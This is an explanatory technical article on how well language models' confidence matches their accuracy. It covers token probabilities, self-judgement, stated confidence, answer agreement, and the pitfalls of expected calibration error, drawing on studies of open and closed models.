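# Calibration of open and closed language models on short and long answers, and the effect of fine-tuning

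## What calibration is and which models can be tested

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, about 70 in every 100 should be correct. The model is overconfident if only 50 are correct, and underconfident if 90 are. The idea is much older than language models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites Glenn Brier's method for scoring probability forecasts, published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and later work on classifiers, which are programs that choose one label from a fixed list. A large language model (LLM) is harder to test than a classifier because its answers are free text of any length, often with many acceptable wordings, and its confidence can show up in more than one place.

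### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks a token, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of these steps:

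$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token of the answer, $y_2$ is the second, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens before it. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

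0.72 is the probability that the model would produce this exact string. Whether it is also the probability that the answer is true is an open question for each model. The two can easily differ, because probability is split between different wordings of a correct answer, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris".

Developers train language models in stages. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of a large body of text. There is some reason to expect its probabilities to be decent, because the training penalises it for giving a high probability to tokens that don't appear. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same next-token loss on a smaller set of example answers, such as conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. Preference and reward training instead raises the probability of answers that people prefer, that a reward model (a second model trained to imitate people's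 ratings) scores highly, or that pass an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistants that companies release, called instruction-tuned models below, have had supervised fine-tuning and usually preference or reward training.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, give the formal condition. Let *S* be the confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer, and let *C* equal 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated when

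$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,1].$$

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *t*, a fraction *t* are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, since one right or wrong answer is not enough to judge whether "70%" was a good figure.

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy (the share of answers that are right) and discrimination (how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones). Three models that each get 70 of the same 100 questions right have the same accuracy.

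A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The second gives 98% confidence to each of its 70 right answers and 90% to each of its 30 wrong ones. It discriminates perfectly, since every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, but it is poorly calibrated. Its average confidence is about 96%, while its accuracy is 70%, and a user who relies on the answers marked 90% will be wrong every time.

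The third gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% confidence to the other 40, of which 16 are right. Both confidence levels match the share of answers that are right, and they also help a reader decide which answers to check.

The second model is easier to fix than the first. Anyone with enough marked answers could build a table that converts its scores to better ones. A table wouldn't help the first model, because that model gives every answer the same score.

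A calibrated model still makes mistakes. Hu and colleagues note that when such a model is 70% confident, it will be wrong 30% of the time. They also distinguish confidence, which applies to one particular answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread of the model's predictions over all possible answers. For example, a model asked for any prime number below 100 might spread its probability evenly over all 25 of them. Its uncertainty would be high, even though whichever one it gave would be correct.

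### Why the number matters

Confidence helps a reader decide whether to check an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right ones that sounded hesitant. They worry about invented court decisions and wrong drug dosages, stated in the same assured tone as everything else. Hedging every reply would not help, because readers still couldn't tell which answers to check.

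An automated agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions by itself, depends more directly on the model's confidence. Suppose an agent may delete files it judges redundant, and a correct deletion saves ten minutes of work while a mistaken one adds ninety. If the agent is correct with probability *p*, the expected saving is 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) minutes, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. An agent that is 95% confident but right 70% of the time will delete the files, expecting to save five minutes, and will lose twenty on average. Its later steps then build on the mistaken deletion. Hu and colleagues describe a similar choice in tool use, where an overconfident model answers from memory when it should have looked something up, and an underconfident one searches for things it could have answered directly.

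Hu and colleagues argue that a system needs a trustworthy measure of its confidence, even if the designer hides it from users, to decide when to answer, when to search and when to call in a person. They are replying to the objection that a little overconfidence is useful because users like direct answers and often want only the single best one. That objection, they say, confuses whether to show confidence with whether to measure it accurately. Their argument seems right, at least where a wrong answer does more harm than an unanswered question.

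### What a tester can see

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. A tester can read the probability it assigns to every token and its hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network from which it computes those probabilities. Often the developer has also released the base model, so the tester can compare answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning.

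A closed model runs on its company's computers and answers through a service. The tester usually gets little besides text, and any other information provided varies by company, model and month.

Access to token probabilities from OpenAI's models depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. *Using GPT-6*, an OpenAI guide, tells developers to drop requests for token probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so testers can apparently get token probabilities from those three, but only for answers produced without reasoning.

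Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's service send requests to Anthropic's Claude models. The layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns that field empty. A tester can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, but each request returns only one answer, so the tester has to send and pay for every repeat separately. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature (the setting for how randomly tokens are chosen) below 1, so the tester cannot request the most likely answer.

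In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, would return log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A log probability is the logarithm of a probability, so 0 means certainty and about −0.69 means one half. Later, in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that the feature had suddenly stopped working on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. Someone, apparently from Google staff, replied that it was intended and that log probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". Forum posts are weak evidence of a company's policy, but these are good evidence that a measurement made on a closed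 model last year may be impossible to repeat on its successor.

Researchers usually measure the calibration of open models by token probabilities and that of closed models by verbalised confidence, a figure the model states in its reply ("I am 80% sure"). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. They add that users and agents rely on stated confidence because they normally see only the text. A fair comparison between open and closed models therefore has to use the same signal for both. Companies rarely let outsiders query the base version of a closed model, so most evidence about the effect of fine-tuning comes from open-weight models.

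Developers could publish calibration results themselves, as OpenAI did in its 2023 report on GPT-4, which included calibration curves showing the effect of RLHF. Hu and colleagues reviewed the reports for major releases since then, from GPT-4o and Claude 3 to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found the same in a smaller review, which they offer as an illustration rather than a full survey. Both reviews include open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, so the metrics are missing from reports on open models too.

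### From a phrase to a page of reasoning

Calibration also depends on what counts as an answer. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) assembles eight tasks and sorts them into phrase, sentence and paragraph levels. Phrase-level reference answers, such as "31" for the smallest prime above 30, average about two tokens. Sentence-level answers are about 26 tokens long in one task and 36 in the other. The paragraph level includes short biographies of about 77 tokens and encyclopaedia-style descriptions of about 104.

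The third paragraph-level task asks questions with many correct answers, such as which characters first appeared in a certain video game. Its responses average 27 tokens, shorter than some sentence-level responses, but Liu and colleagues group them with the paragraphs because each makes several claims, which matters more here than length. They assume that a phrase or sentence expresses one idea and needs only one confidence score. A biography may have the birth year right and the birthplace wrong, so it has no single mark of right or wrong to compare with a confidence score. Averaging a score over all its tokens would also mix the solid claims with the doubtful ones. Researchers therefore usually test paragraphs with claim-level calibration, in which each claim gets its own confidence score and is marked right or wrong separately.

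Long reasoning is a fourth case, which the 2023 study does not test. Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before giving an answer, which may be a single number. That number is as easy to mark as a phrase, but the model's confidence in it is harder to measure because the final token depends on all the working before it. Once a model has written out a calculation that ends in 17, it can give the token "17" a probability close to 1 even if the second line contained a mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore argue that testers should examine the whole chain of reasoning as well as its last line.

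### Three findings from 2023

Liu and colleagues mainly presented a method for improving calibration, but they also compared eight models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters (the paper says seven, but its results cover eight). All eight had to be open-weight because the study took its confidence scores from token probabilities.

In two model families from Meta, LLaMA and Llama 2, larger models were better calibrated on short answers but not necessarily on longer ones. The tests covered three sizes of one family and two of the other. They leave open whether the pattern holds in other families and at the much larger sizes now in use, and whether answer length is the reason it may not hold for longer answers.

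According to the second paper's abstract, models of the GPT family are better calibrated than the LLaMA models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, despite being much smaller. The name "GPT family" is misleading today because it refers to GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-J, an independent model from 2021. Both are base models and very different from ChatGPT. The body of the paper makes the claim only for GPT-2 XL, and notes that the LLaMA models tend to be more accurate. A model that is usually wrong and gives its answers low confidence can be very well calibrated but of little use. It is therefore more useful to know whether families differ in calibration when they are about equally good at the task.

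The third finding is that Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations shared by users, was worse calibrated than LLaMA-13B itself. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning on samples of limited purpose "may lead to worse calibration". One pair of models is not enough to establish whether the cause was the conversations, the training settings, or fine-tuning of any sort. Vicuna's makers also used only supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't cover preference and reward training, which most assistants now go through as well.

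## Getting a confidence score from a generated answer

Liu and colleagues took confidence scores from token probabilities. Testers also ask the model to judge its answer, ask it for its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

### The probability of an answer label

Confidence is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the model runs once and doesn't have to write anything. The tester lists the options as A, B, C and D, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. If A gets 0.60, B gets 0.20, and C and D get 0.05 each, the four letters total 0.90, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing A's 0.60 by 0.90 gives a confidence of 0.67.

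*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Anthropic's own base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, provided that the prompt listed the options. The model could then answer with a single letter, so probability was no longer split among different wordings of the same answer. Putting five solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further.

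A label probability only measures how likely an option is relative to the others. A model can give B a probability of 0.9 because A, C and D are obviously wrong, even with little evidence for B. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. The method also doesn't work for questions without options, which are common.

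### The probability of the whole answer

For free text, the obvious counterpart is the sequence probability, the product of all the token probabilities. It takes little extra computation because the model already computes them as it generates the answer. But the product shrinks with every token, even when each token has a high probability.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected answers to science and mathematics questions whose average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science. One method they tested multiplies token-level scores, and it gave nearly every long answer, right or wrong, a score close to zero. If every token had a probability of 0.99, multiplying the probabilities would give a 286-token answer a score of 0.06 and a 2,403-token answer a score of about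 0.00000000003.

The usual remedy is the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \right)^{1/T}$$

Liu and colleagues used this score. It puts answers of different lengths on the same scale, but it can hide a low probability on a crucial token. Suppose one token decides whether an answer is right, such as the year in a sentence about a battle, and the model gives that token a probability of only 0.10 and every other token 0.95.

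| | 3-token answer | 30-token sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Product, no doubtful token | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Product, one token at 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean, no doubtful token | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean, one token at 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The doubtful token, the year, lowers the geometric mean by 0.50 in the short answer but by only 0.07 in the long one. A system that sends every answer scoring below 0.80 to a person would send the short answer but not the long one, even though the year has the same probability in both. The doubtful token does lower the raw product for the long answer, but a 30-token sentence with no doubtful tokens also gets a raw product of only 0.21.

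A geometric mean is also hard to interpret as a probability because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out, it is no longer the probability that the model would produce the answer. The paper recommends the raw product for short answers and the geometric mean for long ones. On short questions about images, the choice hardly affected how well the paper's own measure, which uses these probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones.

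Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found both length biases in real outputs. With Llama 3.1 8B, confidence from the raw product of token probabilities fell as answers got longer, while confidence from two length-normalised measures rose. In translation, these trends were almost entirely artefacts, because translation quality hardly changed with length. Their correction fits a straight line to the scores as a function of length, then subtracts it. The corrected scores can rank answers, but they aren't probabilities, so they need a further conversion before they can be read as confidence scores.

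Normalising for length doesn't always improve a confidence score, even for long answers, because length can itself indicate whether an answer is correct. On grade-school maths problems, Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions were wrong more often, presumably because harder problems need more steps. They put that part of the trend back into their corrected score. *TokUR* (2025) reports that length normalisation made two token-based scores worse at detecting wrong solutions on three maths datasets. Using length alone, with shorter solutions trusted more, was a competitive method there.

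The confidence score also depends on which prompt precedes the answer when the tester reads the probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open-weight assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer. The answers had an average length-normalised probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. The bare-question score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the score with the original prompt was above accuracy in all 20, so a tester could have reported either underconfidence or overconfidence from the same answers.

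The prompt also changed how the answers ranked. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 57% after the bare question to 76% after the original prompt. Kim and Kang recommend using the original prompt when a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, and they ask researchers always to publish the full prompt. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction, so reporting only whether the prompt asked for a confidence figure is not enough.

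### P(True): the model judges its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also found a way to apply label probabilities to free text. The model first answers the question normally. The tester then puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence score, called P(True), is the probability of the "True" label. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) divides it by the total for the two possible replies:

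$$\text{P(True)} = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

"True", "TRUE" and "True" with a space in front can be three different tokens, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) first adds up the probabilities of such variants.

P(True) avoids the problems of length and wording because the judgement is a single token whether the answer is one word or a page. It requires a second run of the model over the question and answer. It also needs token probabilities, although a tester can approximate them on a closed model by asking for the judgement repeatedly and counting how often the model replies "True".

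Judging its own answers was harder for a model than judging options people wrote. A model's own mistakes tend to be answers it rates as plausible. P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but it was reasonably calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues improved the results further by showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct. For a question about the third US president, the model might see James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and then judge whether "James Monroe" was correct. This helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on code and written-out maths solutions.

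Later results for P(True) are mixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares methods by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. On a set of school science questions, the small model Phi-2 had an ECE of 0.06 to 0.08 with self-judgement, depending on the prompt, and 0.13 with length-averaged token probabilities. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.32 to 0.34 with self-judgement and 0.38 with token probabilities. Self-judgement was better for both models, but an average gap of at least 32 points is still very large.

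Müller and colleagues got worse results on long scientific answers from instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Many of these models gave their answers a P(True) close to 1, and the scores had no meaningful relation to correctness. They suggest this happens because fine-tuning often leads a model to put almost all its probability on one label. P(True) is a label probability, so it would have the same problem.

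Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. They called this P(IK), for "I know". The predictor was well calibrated on trivia questions like those it was trained on, but often poorly on other tasks. It scores the question rather than a particular answer, and it requires access to the model's parameters.

### Stated confidence

The method that takes the least computation is verbalised confidence, which means asking the model to state its confidence as a number. It adds a few tokens and works through any service that returns text, but most base models can't follow the instruction.

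Much of the interest in asking a model to state its confidence goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023). They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on short factual questions from three sets, which covered trivia, school science and common misconceptions. In the basic version, the model gave its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess was correct. In other versions, it gave several guesses with a probability for each, gave its confidence in a second message, or chose a phrase from a scale running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted these phrases to numbers using an existing survey of what such phrases meant to 123 people.

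For assistants of that generation, stated confidence was often better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, and in many cases it halved ECE. On trivia, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.140 with answer probabilities to 0.068 when it stated a confidence for a single guess, and to 0.050 with two guesses. On science questions, a single guess barely helped (0.256 to 0.234), but four guesses lowered ECE to 0.065. Tian and colleagues based the use of several guesses on the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first did not help. Claude 1's ECE on the science questions, however, rose from 0.216 to 0.265 when it stated a confidence for a single guess.

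The "answer probabilities" in this comparison were estimates. Most of the companies did not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with agreement among only ten answers.

The 2026 studies are less encouraging. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open and closed models on six question sets. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the hard sets and mostly underconfident on the easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have long known in people. One explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more than confidence. A model that gives 85% confidence on every question will look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident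 on an easy one, so a result from one test is weak evidence about the model in general.

Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the type of question by asking models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability, so individual answers don't have to be marked right or wrong. For guesses within 1 year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, while the real figure was 9.6%.

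ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. They used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. The models' scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, while a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking an option at random and stating 25% every time. Stated confidence can evidently work well in the best recent models, at least on short questions with options, but a tester can't assume that it works in a particular one.

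Stated confidence seems to work worst in small open-weight models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Kim and Kang supplied answers to their five models and had them write only the probability. On average, the models gave a correct answer 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. Müller and colleagues found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models on long scientific answers, and only a slight improvement in reasoning models.

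On very hard problems, stated confidence may still help with ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each and then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it did not, the settled one had the higher stated probability 71% of the time. This is clearly better than the 50% expected from a random ranking, and would help somewhat in deciding which problems to try first.

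Whether stated confidence beats token probabilities today depends partly on how a study measures them. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found hardly any difference for GPT-4o on three fact-checking datasets, with an ECE of 0.37 for both methods on one dataset, 0.20 against 0.22 on another and 0.40 against 0.41 on the third. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the prompt used to read the token probabilities changed which method had the lower ECE in 8 of 20 cases. The 2023 result is best read as applying only to the particular assistants, short factual questions and ten-sample baseline that the study used.

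### Answer agreement

A tester can also base the confidence score on how consistently the model answers, rather than on what it says about its confidence. The tester asks the same question many times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the share of answers in the largest group as the score. If seven of ten answers mean "Paris", the score for Paris is 0.70. To score an existing answer, the tester uses the share of new samples that match it.

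This method works on both open and closed models. Grouping is easy when the answers are letters or numbers. For free text, the tester usually needs another language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and that model can wrongly merge different answers or separate equivalent ones. The main drawback is the number of tokens generated. Müller and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt, and ten answers of 2,403 tokens each total about 24,000 tokens.

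Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examine the statistics of this score in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* and call their framework Sem-ECE. They study two ways to estimate the true probability of the model's most likely answer, counting all wordings of it together. The same-sample estimator picks the most common answer in a set of samples and reports its share of that set. The held-out estimator picks the most common answer in one set and reports its share of a separate set. Both select the same answer and differ only in the confidence they assign to it.

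The same-sample estimator is biased upwards. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question and gives each with probability 0.50. Ten samples split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise one answer is ahead by chance, and the estimator uses the leading answer's share, which averages 0.62. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. In ten fresh samples, the chosen answer's share averages 0.50, because those samples weren't used to choose it.

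The held-out estimator also has a problem, though a smaller one, when one answer is slightly more likely than the other. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. If the tester chooses the more frequent answer in ten samples and breaks ties with a coin toss, it picks the less likely answer about 27% of the time. The held-out score then averages 0.55, while the same-sample score averages 0.65. The held-out score underestimates the probability of the model's most likely answer, but it is right on average for the answers the tester picked, which are the ones a user would see.

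Wang and colleagues prove that both errors disappear as the number of samples grows, and very quickly when one answer is clearly the most likely. They drew 50 answers per question and averaged the held-out score over ten random splits into halves of 25. The held-out score's ECE was no higher than the same-sample score's in any of 15 pairings of model and question set. Part of this advantage may be accidental, because the models were overconfident and any method that lowers an overconfident model's scores will usually lower its measured error. Wang and colleagues' own analysis shows that on some questions where the top answers are fairly close, the held-out score has the smaller ECE only because it falls below the value that unlimited sampling would give.

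Tian and colleagues' baseline used the same ten samples to choose an answer and to estimate its confidence, so the winner's curse must have inflated the estimates somewhat. This inflation probably doesn't explain much of their result, because calibration did not meaningfully improve when they repeated the ChatGPT test with 20 samples.

Neither estimator measures correctness. If a model answers "Sydney" whenever it is asked for the capital of Australia, its agreement is 1.00 and it is always wrong. Taking more samples, or holding some of them out, only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats its mistake. Agreement can also be misleadingly low when a prompt has many correct answers, such as a request for any prime number below 100. A tester still has to compare agreement with marked answers, as with any other confidence score.

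How well calibrated agreement is depends on the questions. Of the four methods that Müller and colleagues tried on long answers, only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated, and this held across model families. Their tasks all had a definite option or number to check, and they found no sign that models were systematically repeating the same mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Wang and colleagues found an ECE above 0.4 for all five commercial models they tested, even with held-out samples. Agreement seems to be the best signal available for long reasoning that ends in a short answer, but it can be badly overconfident when the questions are far too hard for the model.

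Comparing whole answers is hard when they are paragraphs, because two biographies of the same person almost never say exactly the same things, so testers have to compare individual claims instead.

The table shows where each method fits. For closed models, "if available" means that the service returns token probabilities, which many no longer do.

| Method | Extra cost per answer | Open models | Closed models | Short answers | Long answers |
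|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability (A, B, C, D) | None, if the answer is a letter | Yes | If available | Good fit where there are options | Scores only the final choice |
| Sequence probability | None | Yes | If available | Good fit for a few tokens | Poor; falls towards zero |
| Length-normalised probability | None | Yes | If available | Usable | Poor for a whole answer; hides a single doubt |
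| P(True) | One more run | Yes, preferably with worked examples | If available, or by repeated asking | Usable | Weak in many assistant models |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Assistants only; weak in small ones | Yes | Varies greatly by model | Weak so far |
| Answer agreement | Roughly 10 to 50 more answers, plus grouping | Yes | Yes | Good fit, at a price | Best option if there is a short final answer; otherwise compare claims |

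## Calculating expected calibration error and reading it correctly

Whichever method supplies the confidence scores, a tester records a score for each answer and whether the answer was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes these records in a single number. Most calibration papers report ECE, but a low value can mean several different things.

### The formula, worked on 1,000 answers

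The tester first sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. Liu and colleagues, for example, used ten bins, each 0.1 wide. In every bin the tester compares the average confidence with the share of answers that are right, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

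$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, $M$ is the number of bins and $N$ is the total number of answers. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so overconfidence and underconfidence both count as error.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
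|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.35 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| All | 1,000 | 660 | 0.66 | | 0.130 |

The ECE is 0.13, so confidence and accuracy differ by 13 percentage points on average. The ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues add a signed calibration gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 0.77 − 0.66 = 0.11, which is positive, so the model is overconfident overall. The signed gap is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence at 0.35 cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

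A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. The idea goes back to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model has points at (0.95, 0.80) and (0.75, 0.60), both 0.15 below the diagonal, and one at (0.35, 0.40), slightly above it. The diagram makes it easy to see that the model is overconfident on the answers it is surest of. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point. The diagram should also show these counts, or a bin of five answers looks as important as a bin of 500. Müller and colleagues shade each bin by its size and print the number on it.

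### How ECE misleads

Suppose a second model gives each of the same 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.66, the overall accuracy. All the answers fall into one bin, its point lies on the diagonal, and the ECE is 0. This is a better ECE than the first model's, even though the first model's scores separate a group of answers that is 80% correct from a group that is 40% correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that anyone can push ECE towards zero in this way.

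Something similar happens in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals on 842 questions, with an overall accuracy of 28%. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE than a consensus score based on the model's behaviour because it stayed close to 28%. In nine of the ten groups of results, stated confidence never rose above 50%, even for correct answers.

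Scores can also pile up at the top of the scale, as in many instruction-tuned models. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation. Later correction can repair ordinary overconfidence but not polarisation, because the scores no longer rank the answers. ECE then mostly reflects accuracy. A model that always gives 0.99 will have an ECE of 0.04 on a test where it is right 95% of the time and 0.49 where it is right half the time, though its confidence is equally useless on both. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* gives the same warning about tests with high accuracy. The same caution applies to the low ECE of GPT-2 XL, at the other end of the scale.

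Chance also produces an ECE above zero. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.50. It will rarely get exactly 50 of them right. The number varies with a standard deviation of 5, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.04.$$

These gaps don't cancel across bins, because ECE ignores their sign. If a perfectly calibrated model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a test with 1,000 answers in ten equal bins will give an ECE of about 0.03. With 100 answers it will be about 0.10. Using more bins makes this worse, since each holds fewer answers: 50 bins for the same 1,000 answers give about 0.07. An ECE of 0.03 may therefore be as good as perfect, and a small study will tend to report worse calibration than a large one of the same model. (Mistakes in the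 marking are a separate problem, because the formula treats every mark as correct.)

In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can overestimate the true error, and that the number of bins that gives the least bias changes with the sample size. But too few bins can hide errors. With a single bin, the 1,000 answers in the table have an ECE of 0.11 rather than 0.13.

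ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. In a contrived example, 100 answers have a confidence of 0.69 and are 80% correct, and another 100 have a confidence of 0.71 and are 60% correct. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.70, which separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.11. With fifteen equal-width bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.67 to 0.73, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is 0.

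Stated confidence is especially sensitive to the choice of bins because models mostly give a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and most replies were values such as 90, 95 and 100. The ECE with 10 bins differed from the ECE with 20 by up to about 13%, for example 0.100 compared with 0.113. A score of exactly 90% also lies on a bin edge with either number of bins, so the software has to assign it to the bin above or below.

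### Adaptive bins and SmoothECE

One remedy is to give each bin the same number of answers rather than the same width. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that on questions with four options, the chosen option rarely has a probability below 0.25, so the lowest equal-width bins hold few or no answers and their accuracy is mostly noise. The paper sets the number of bins by the Sturges rule, log₂ *N* + 1 rounded up, with a minimum of five. For 1,000 answers, this gives 11 bins. In the simulations with image classifiers, equal-count bins were generally less biased than equal-width ones.

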